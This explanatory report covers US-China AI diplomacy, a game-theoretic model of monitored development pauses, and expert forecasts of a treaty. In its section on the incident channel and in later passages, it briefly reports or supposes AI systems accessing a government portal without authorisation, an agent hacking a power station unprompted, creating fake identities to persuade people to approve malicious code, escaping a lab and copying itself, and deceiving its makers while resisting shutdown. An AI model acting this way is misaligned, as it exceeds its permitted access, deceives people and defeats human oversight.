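*F* is the leader's capability, *F*ᴮ is the follower's, and *t* is time in months. The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed *a* and grows at rate γ as the follower gets more compute. The parameter φ accounts for the help researchers get from better AI. The second term is what the follower learns from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap between them each month and stops once the follower catches up.

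The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that stayed paused. It can be much longer than the leader's head start. Suppose the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower gains 4 points from its own research and closes 12 per cent of the remaining gap by copying. It starts by gaining 16 points a month, which would close the gap in just over six months. But there is less to copy as the gap narrows, so the follower needs about 11 and a half months if its own research continues at the same speed.

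Gan's main example assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up, with copying initially providing 81 per cent of its progress. Compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of the follower's research every year, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could catch up if it cheated. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though neither country has cheated and the gap in capability has not changed.

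The response window is the time a country has to act on a rival's breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. For the leader, it is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. If the follower needed 12 months to catch up and the leader needed two months to restart, the window would be ten months.

### When monitoring is worth its price

In the model, two governments can sustain a pause only if enough monitoring to deter cheating costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating. For two countries with the same payoffs, the condition is

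ξ/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η

The left side is the amount of monitoring needed, where ξ measures the temptation to cheat and *w* is the response window. The right side is the most monitoring either country would pay for. *C* is the value of a mutual pause, *R* is the value of a race, and η is the price of monitoring.

In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 points to each country and a race is worth 1. Secretly breaking the pause is worth 3.2 if the rival doesn't discover it in time. If the rival does discover it in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries are back in a race. With a chance *q* of discovery, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, so it is no better than keeping the agreement once *q* reaches about 32 per cent.

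Gan measures monitoring by the rate at which it would uncover a breakout. A 32 per cent chance of discovery within 12 months requires a rate of about 0.032 a month, and halving the time available doubles the required rate. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 points times the monthly rate. Cooperation raises that payoff by only 1.5 points, so neither country would accept a rate above 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to have a 32 per cent chance of uncovering a breakout. This is the critical window, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9 of the pause. By month 24, adequate monitoring would lower each country's payoff by 1.8 points, leaving it at 0.7, less than the country would get from a race.

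Deterrence in this sense can work even when cheating would probably succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout has a 68 per cent chance of success, and the agreement holds only because a cheat has so much to lose. If a government insisted on reducing that chance to 10 per cent, it would need about 0.19 discoveries a month at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for.

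The table shows how Gan's result changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Version of the example | Follower's catch-up time less restart time, at the start (months) | Critical window (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 12.0 | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
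| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.79 | Never |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.0 | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Follower has equal compute but is still six months behind | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never |

Matched safety research helps the agreement last because it makes the pause safer, and therefore more valuable, without making a breakout more attractive. Inspectors would have to verify this research too, but the agreement would still last longer if monitoring costs rose by less than about 27 per cent.

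Equal compute shortens the window because the follower then relies entirely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At half the usual cost, an agreement could start, but Gan's formula implies it would last only about five months.

These results are discouraging for close rivals. With no copying and the usual monitoring costs, an agreement would work only if the leader were 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter as much. The Asia Society estimates the American lead at only two or three months. If the countries were level, any secret advance would immediately put the country that made it in front. An agreement could then work only if a small lead were not decisive. If it took 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive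 lead, cooperation could last until month 12.4, but if it took six, cooperation could not begin.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring without evidence about what governments would accept. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last.

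The dates between which cooperation is possible are sensitive to the assumed danger of a race. Shared danger gives both countries a reason to pause, but too much of it can weaken the threat that deters cheating. The main example assumes a 40 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause eventually makes a race less deadly and the threat believable, but cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At 28 per cent, cooperation offers so little benefit that the agreement fails almost immediately.

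The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is enough to win. In the main example, however, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpassed human scientists in every field, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36-month pause. If only being first to that final milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

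The model counts the money spent on monitoring but leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspections might reveal, which makes it too optimistic. Leaving out repeated renewal has the opposite effect, because governments that expected to renew an agreement many times would have more reason to keep it. Even when an agreement could hold, both countries may still race if each expects the other to.

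Growing compute shrinks the window in every version that has one, so this effect is more reliable than any particular date. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement in the main example would last only until month 10.9.

### What to do about growing compute

This effect is a particular problem for Plan A, which includes a five-year pause and a great deal of new construction. The plan would put America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the rival could quickly reach and destroy them if the deal collapsed, so that neither country could use them to race.

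In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that a government could detect a breakout and destroy the data centres in time. He calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimates, a leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

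A country might decide not to punish another for breaking an agreement to limit AI development. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its data centres and join the race to develop AI. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but here that fear would discourage countries from enforcing the deal. To prevent a quick recovery, the enforcing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

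Davidson leans towards limiting hardware first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could allow more chips later if this went well, whereas closing data centres that people already depended on would be much harder. But secret projects can steal software more easily than hardware, and AI built this way might be harder to understand.

MIRI's draft also restricts research and would let the executive council cap the number of AI chips made each year. A cap would directly address the cause of the shrinking window, and inspectors could check it at a small number of factories. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips, which might lengthen a breakout to a decade or more, but they were not convinced that the extra safety would be worth the loss of useful AI. Even a cap would meet strong resistance from the companies that make and buy chips. Davidson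 points out that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied Washington to lift export controls on its products.

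## What the United States and China have agreed so far

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American official has also described a broader understanding about military decisions, but the official Chinese account of the relevant meeting doesn't mention it. The two countries have not agreed to limit the development of AI or to inspect each other's data centres.

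### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks six months earlier, at a summit in California. In Geneva, the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The governments issued separate summaries afterwards and no joint statement. The talks produced no commitments, and the two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

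Biden and Xi made more progress at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar statements about their own nuclear weapons, but China had not. The leaders also called for prudence in developing AI for military use.

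The Lima statement had no legal force. It didn't define human control or provide for any checks on compliance. An AI system could still analyse radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a launch, as long as a person made the final decision. That person might have only a few minutes and no way to verify the analysis. Both countries also gave up little by making the promise, because neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The statement ruled out one use of AI but didn't limit how capable either country's systems could be.

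### Beijing, May 2026

The next step came under Donald Trump, who visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, *The Wall Street Journal* reported a week before the visit that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Relations over AI were poor at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

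The two governments gave different accounts of the summit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. Guo gave no date or agenda. Two days earlier, the White House had published a fact sheet that didn't mention AI. It covered new boards of trade and investment, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion of farm products a year, and shared positions on Iran and North Korea.

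Trump's remarks to reporters on the flight home suggested that he and Xi had discussed little about AI beyond cooperating on safety standards, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the leaders had not discussed export controls on chips. CSIS noted that China had issued a statement about the dialogue but the United States had not yet done so.

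Fudan University (2026) considered the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and thought the summit had helped make discussion of the subject more pragmatic. The American and Chinese technology specialists whom Stanford's DigiChina project consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve. In May the dialogue had not yet begun, and only one of the two governments had announced an intention to hold it.

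### Two versions of the Washington agreement

The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the session was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Berkowitz reported that Bessent focused on setting up an incident channel. The Americans proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

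The White House published the results of the state visit late on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed them the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
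| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two passages are otherwise so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together. The White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's text calls it "AI", as Xi and his foreign minister still do. The dialogue's title is therefore not evidence that the two governments share a view about superintelligence. It may even make superintelligence harder to discuss, since Trump's officials now use the word to mean AI in general.

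Neither government gave the details that would make the channel useful: which incidents it would cover, how much each side would tell the other, and when it would open. They also set no rules for testing models and no limits on building them. ABC News described the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. The statement also included a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The memorandum might help if an AI system caused a military scare, though it was not about AI.

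Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on crisis management and talks between lower-level officials as an attempt to make the relationship depend less on the two presidents. This is a fair reason to value small steps, because officials who know each other and have practised using the channel they run might prevent a misunderstanding before the presidents could meet.

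The presidents seemed to want different things. During the visit, Xi said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes the post as a sign that he still opposed new guardrails.

Their officials also disagreed about whether the dialogue should contribute to global rules on AI. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". When a reporter asked Guo on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, he replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October China's foreign minister, Wang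 Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

### What an incident channel could do

Some commentators compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. An AI channel would also have to deal with uncertainty about who or what had caused an incident.

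Suppose an AI agent run by an American company broke into the network of a Chinese power station without being told to. Beijing might assume American intelligence was behind the attack. Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened, but it could say the same about a deliberate attack. Technical details that helped the Chinese operators shut the agent out would be more convincing, because a real attacker would not want to give them away.

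Two incidents show why the definition matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August news emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Neither incident was an attack on China, so the United States would probably not have had to report them if the channel covered only threats to the other country's national security. A wider definition would give China earlier warning of dangerous behaviour but also require the United States to disclose embarrassing failures by its leading companies.

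Governments would find it hardest to report a loss of control over their most advanced systems. A warning that a secret model had escaped might save the other country from serious harm, but it would also reveal that the model existed and roughly what it could do. The government might first try to contain the model quietly, delaying the warning past the point when it would have been most useful. The September texts do not address this problem. Six weeks later Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, which suggests that it was not yet working.

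### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before their release and on keeping human judgement in command. Exchanging advice on tests would be a modest advance, because each government might learn what the other considers dangerous.

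The meeting lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a phrase that both governments now use for their whole relationship, but the account does not connect the plan with AI or list any agreement on AI.

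Trump gave a slightly different impression when he told NBC that he and Xi had a strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The two leaders like the idea of guardrails but have not yet agreed on any, despite the word "Agree" in the headline. On the same day Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

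#### What Bessent said about military decisions

Bessent made the largest claim about Shenzhen in a CNBC interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He considered this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

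Later in the interview, Bessent described the understanding as a rule that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. That is a much weaker promise than requiring humans to take part in every military decision, which would bar a drone from choosing its own target and a ship's automatic guns from firing at an incoming missile until a sailor approved. A rule that covers only the launch of major operations would let a general order an attack and leave every later decision to AI. Bessent mentioned other safeguards, but the report of the interview doesn't describe them.

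The military understanding would cover far more than the 2024 Lima statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons. But both governments published the same commitment in 2024, while the public has only Bessent's spoken summary of the 2026 understanding. His summary may well be accurate, since it is consistent with Xi's public call for human control. Still, if the two countries later disagreed about an autonomous weapon, Chinese officials could say that Xi had only stated a general principle, and the Americans would have no shared text to cite.

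#### New chip controls in the same week

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own.

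He insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions. He also argued that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The two positions are compatible as long as the agreements do not restrict the competition itself. A country can keep humans in charge of its weapons and still train its next model as quickly as possible, but it could not train that quickly under a cap on training.

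Nothing the two governments have agreed to since 2024 limits how capable an AI either country may build, how much compute it may use or how fast it may develop AI. US chip controls slow Chinese companies down, but China did not agree to them.

#### The missing November session

It is unclear whether the session of the AI dialogue planned for November took place. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one, and Bessent did not report results from one after the summit. Officials held a video conference on 13 November, but it was the first meeting of the Board of Trade, which deals with tariffs. The two governments may have met on AI without announcing it, counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or not held the session. A private session might have been useful, but without published results, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether they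 have begun to compare tests or define an incident.

### Did expecting AGI lead to these agreements?

The September agreement came amid fears about AGI and superintelligence, but the timing alone does not show that those fears led to it. Earlier that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Another safety researcher at the company warned of a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown and argued that stricter regulation would require cooperation between the United States and China. Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed some of his company's work.

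But Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold the dialogue, and American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva two years earlier, when Biden was president, so the warnings of September 2026 cannot have caused either decision. They might have made the incident channel more urgent. In the week of the summit, OpenAI publicly called for secure channels between governments and operators of critical infrastructure, though Bessent had already been working on the American proposal.

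Neither government accepted the warnings at first. Trump called them part of a conspiracy to help China win the AI race, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's as "fearmongering" intended to help the United States. The tone softened before the summit, but these early reactions are hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared fear of AGI brought the two sides together.

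#### Cyberattacks and other present dangers

The agreements fit the dangers of existing AI better than those of AGI, since an alert system could already help with cyberattacks. Bessent's main complaint about Chinese models was that attackers were already using them. In September Xi spoke of guarding together against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", which is also a present problem.

This explanation does not account for everything. Xi's repeated demand for human control might refer to systems that escape their makers' control. The incidents with the OpenAI and Anthropic models show that officials can worry about that without imagining AGI, but the same incidents could also lead them to expect worse from more capable systems. A government may not separate its concerns about current AI from its concerns about AGI, because a loss of control over current systems is one of the few pieces of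 evidence it has about future ones.

#### The trade truce

Trade explains the form of the 2026 talks well. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side, and China's commerce ministry announced the first session. The September agreement on AI came in the same package as a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each country and a two-month extension of the trade truce. Guo called the AI dialogue integral to a stable overall relationship. Both governments wanted to show progress, and they could agree to talk about AI without giving anything up, even while they argued about chips.

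George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group who was in Shenzhen for the summit, said the two sides might start with farm trade, a relatively easy subject, to build trust. He described AI and chip controls as contentious by comparison. His remark therefore supports the trade explanation only for AI talks that require no concessions. The truce also does not explain why the two countries chose AI over other subjects, or why Biden and Xi discussed it in 2024.

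#### Domestic politics and prestige

Trump may also have wanted to reassure Americans worried about AI. A dialogue with China would let him show he was acting on their concerns without regulating American companies. The evidence for this is thin, since he was publicly calling the fears a hoax ten days before the state visit. The Republican losses in the November midterms came too late to explain the September agreement, and the domestic benefit Chen saw in a deal after the elections was again from farm trade.

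Prestige is a more plausible motive, particularly for China. Guo described the two countries as the "two leading AI powers" when he announced the dialogue in May, and a two-country dialogue puts China on an equal footing with the United States. American officials also had something to gain. Bessent spoke of showing how two nations could combine competition with the "responsibilities of leadership". But governments that wanted only prestige would have little reason to work on an alert system, which brings them no credit unless something goes wrong.

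#### What would tell the explanations apart

These motives can operate together, and the agreements so far are too modest to show how much each one contributed. Suppose an observer thought there was a 50 per cent chance that fear of AGI had an important influence on the two governments. If they were 90 per cent likely to agree to talks and a channel with that fear, and 70 per cent likely without it, the agreement should raise the observer's estimate only to about 56 per cent. If they instead signed a verified limit on development, which they were 10 per cent likely to do with that fear and 0.5 per cent likely to do without it, the estimate should rise to about 95 per cent. These numbers are invented, but agreements that commit governments to little are weak evidence of strong beliefs, because governments have so many other reasons to make them.

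The details of future talks would be more informative.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Expected AGI | Officials compare forecasts, discuss AI that automates AI research, or offer to give up some speed or compute |
| Dangers of existing AI | They define incidents mainly as cyberattacks and other misuse, and use the channel for them |
| The trade truce | The AI talks stop when trade talks fail, even though the risks from AI have not changed |
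| Domestic politics | New promises follow elections and public scares more closely than new evidence about AI |
| Prestige | Leaders announce dialogues at summits, but specialists do little work between them |

Records of what officials told their leaders would be better evidence, but they may not be available for decades. For now, the choice of delegates is a useful clue. If Bessent and Chinese trade officials continue to run the talks, AI is probably one item in a wider economic bargain. Sending scientists who test advanced models would suggest that the governments want to understand the risks, and sending experts on nuclear command would suggest that they are turning Bessent's military understanding into rules.

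The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, which allows an earlier test. If it lapsed and the two governments still held AI talks, trade would seem less important as a motive. If they renewed it and continued the talks, that would reveal little, because all the explanations predict that outcome.

If leaders expect AGI, that could also help explain why the two governments have agreed to so little. A president who thought AGI would decide which country dominated the world might tighten chip controls just before a summit and refuse any limit on development. But he might do the same to protect an ordinary commercial or military lead. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but find it very difficult to take strong action together because of how much they value AI for global competition.

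## How likely experts think an agreement is, and what could trigger one

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, but few experts expect limits on AI development to follow soon. Forecasters put the chance of such limits before 2029 at about one in eleven. Many people who want such limits think something will have to frighten both governments first.

### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

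In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked experts how countries would govern the most capable ("frontier") AI in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses. The council gathered them between 30 April and 16 June by emailing its members and a network of foreign policy institutes around the world.

About 84 per cent of the respondents came from North America and only 3 per cent from East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey is weak evidence of what Chinese experts expect. Two in five of those who gave their age were 65 or older. On a five-point scale, 73 per cent rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five, compared with 39 per cent for AI.

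Respondents predicted where AI governance would fall in 2035 on a scale from 0, where each major country runs its own competing system, to 100, where all major countries follow common rules and have a way of enforcing them. More than 80 per cent chose a number below 50, and the median was 29.

The largest group thought that a deal between the United States and China was the most likely catalyst for a binding agreement among many countries. This result ranks the possible catalysts but doesn't show how likely any of them is. Brandt and Segal call a deal between the two countries "a dim prospect" in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, a shorter article on the same survey.

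How much such a deal would achieve depends on how many countries or companies can build frontier AI by then. About 46 per cent of respondents expected only two or three to have the ability, and 54 per cent expected dozens. Hardly anyone chose the middle of the scale. The United States and China could address most of the danger between them if only two or three can build it, but they would also have to persuade or restrain many others if dozens can. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected only two or three, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or older.

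The council also asked how various events would change these expectations.

| Event | Effect on governance | Effect on who can build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident | More than 70% expect more common rules, 9% expect little effect | More than 60% expect fewer builders |
| Binding international treaty | More than 70% expect more common rules | 43% expect fewer builders |
| Large protests against AI | 44% expect more common rules, 35% expect little effect | 22% expect fewer builders, 25% expect more, 54% expect little effect |
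| US-China conflict | 53% expect more fragmentation | 53% expect fewer builders |

In the full results, more than 70 per cent of respondents think a serious accident would push countries towards common rules if it happened, and a similar share think the same of a treaty. Even a small push counts, so the 70 per cent would include someone who expected an accident to move governance from 29 to 35 on the scale, which would still mean mostly separate national rules. In their shorter article, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70 per cent consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

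### Forecasts of a treaty

In June 2026, 144 Metaculus users collectively gave a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. The site lists this forecast with Anthony's question about AGI.

Two older Metaculus questions concern a looser kind of agreement, any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about when the US and China will both have signed one, and had 19 forecasters in January 2025. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about when both will be parties to one, which usually means ratifying it too. A later Metaculus collection, *Forecasting AI Futures*, gives forecasts for both questions from October 2025, when 26 people had answered the first and 22 the second.

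| Question | Date of forecast | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries have signed | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both countries have signed | October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Both countries are parties | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both countries are parties | October 2025 | 16% | 25% | Not listed |

It makes sense for answers to the two questions to differ somewhat, because countries do not always ratify what they sign. In 1996, the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has never ratified it. But with so few forecasters, a handful of newcomers can change the result a lot. The forecast that both countries would sign by 2035 fell by 19 percentage points in nine months, and the totals don't show whether people changed their minds or different people answered.

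The 9 per cent forecast is newer and comes from more people. It looks much lower partly because its deadline is earlier. If the chance of an agreement stayed the same each year, 9 per cent before 2029 would become about 12 per cent before 2030. That is close to the 16 per cent that the smaller group gave for a treaty that might only monitor AI.

All these forecasts are older than the September agreement, which CBS News covered in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A channel for reporting incidents does not limit development, so it would not count as success on the 2029 question, but it might make forecasters more hopeful. The Metaculus date for general AI, which appears alongside Anthony's question, was February 2033 in June and has since moved almost three years earlier. An earlier date leaves less time to negotiate but could make leaders more worried.

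Forecasters are more hopeful about institutions that need not include both the United States and China. In July 2026, 86 people on Metaculus put the chance that there would be a new international organization focused on AI safety before 2029 at 35 per cent. To count, it would need to include at least three members of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. China is not in the G7, and three members could take part without the United States, so this forecast is weak evidence about a deal between Washington and Beijing.

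People close to the Trump administration have been blunter. *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a former official who told Politico, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI." Two days later, the two presidents announced their dialogue and incident channel. The official probably meant a grand bargain, which the summit did not produce.

### The odds of Plan A

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20 per cent. Because the group wants the plan to succeed, this low estimate is more persuasive than the same figure would be from an opponent. It is not directly comparable with the 9 per cent on Metaculus, because Plan A requires far more than an agreement to limit frontier AI and the estimate also covers the years after 2029.

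One reason for the low odds is that the two countries would still argue about power even if both feared AI. Friedman lists what they would have to settle, including who keeps the lead, who sets the limits on AI and who inspects sites with military links. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would like those terms, but Washington might reject them for the same reason. If the deal instead kept America far ahead, Beijing would see it as a way of holding China down.

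Daniel Kokotajlo now favours starting before all this is settled. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he suggests that the United States regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He expects Chinese companies to slow down too, as do others who see them as fast followers. The United States could take the first step without trusting China, but it would have to accept a shrinking lead while it waited for an answer.

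A reader who commented on the *AI 2040* announcement argued that most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects and would connect them only if they already believed in a race to superintelligence. The plan therefore needs something to change their minds by about 2028.

### Why alarm might have to come first

Strict limits on AI would cost governments money, slow economic growth and perhaps reduce military power. Forecasts and expert warnings have so far failed to persuade leaders to accept these losses. The argument for a trigger is that leaders will accept them only once fear of an extreme danger has spread among senior officials, and perhaps among voters.

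An accident is the most obvious event that could trigger an agreement, but there are others. Researchers might show convincingly that an AI had deceived its makers and resisted attempts to shut it down. A president might hear a warning from someone he trusted. Concern might also build slowly, without any single event setting it off.

An agreement might be possible even if only one government is alarmed. That government could offer its rival something in return for accepting limits, such as lower tariffs or access to chips, even if the rival thought the danger was exaggerated. In practice, both governments would probably hear about a major accident at the same time, and unusual caution in one country might lead officials in the other to take the risk more seriously.

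Governments need much less alarm to reach smaller agreements. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. The summit produced the incident channel but no limits on development.

The trigger must also come early enough, because negotiations on a serious limit could easily take years. The headline of CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* includes the words "before it's too late". If an accident in 2031 convinced the U.S. and Chinese governments, and they needed four years to agree on rules and inspections, the deal would arrive in 2035. That would be about two decades before AGI by the expert panel's estimate, but two years after it by AI safety leaders' median estimate.

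Waiting for an accident could also leave little time to negotiate. The systems most likely to frighten governments are very capable ones, so a convincing scare may come shortly before AI that nobody can control. Leaders could act faster, while they were still frightened, if engineers had already tested ways to monitor data centres and officials from both countries had already discussed a draft. They might also begin with an informal agreement and leave a treaty for later.

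### How likely a serious accident is

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AI accidents and attacks. In the resulting report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 per cent, and the public's figure was 35 per cent.

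Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event ever happens, there is a 25 per cent chance of it coming by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2035. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of about 16 per cent by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035. These overall figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians.

Even a fairly likely accident might add little to the chance of an agreement. Suppose one accident in three led to serious negotiations, and half of those negotiations finished in time. If the chance of an accident by 2035 is 31 per cent, the chance that one occurs and leads to a timely agreement would be about 5 per cent (31 per cent divided by six). Both fractions are invented, but each further condition for an agreement lowers its probability in the same way.

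The type of accident would also matter. Panellists most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by failures of military systems. A faulty program that cut off a city's power might lead to stricter rules for power companies without making anyone fear AGI. An AI that escaped from a laboratory and copied itself could do more to persuade leaders that they might lose control of AI, even if it did no damage and so did not count towards the panel's forecast.

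The panel also considered a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. An agreement that came after such a disaster would have failed at its main purpose. Some panellists thought that smaller events would frighten governments into protecting people before anything on that scale could happen, so their forecasts of catastrophe already assume that such events sometimes prompt governments to act.

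### What followed the Cuban missile crisis

The best-known case of a scare that led rivals to agree is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a hotline between them. On 5 August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

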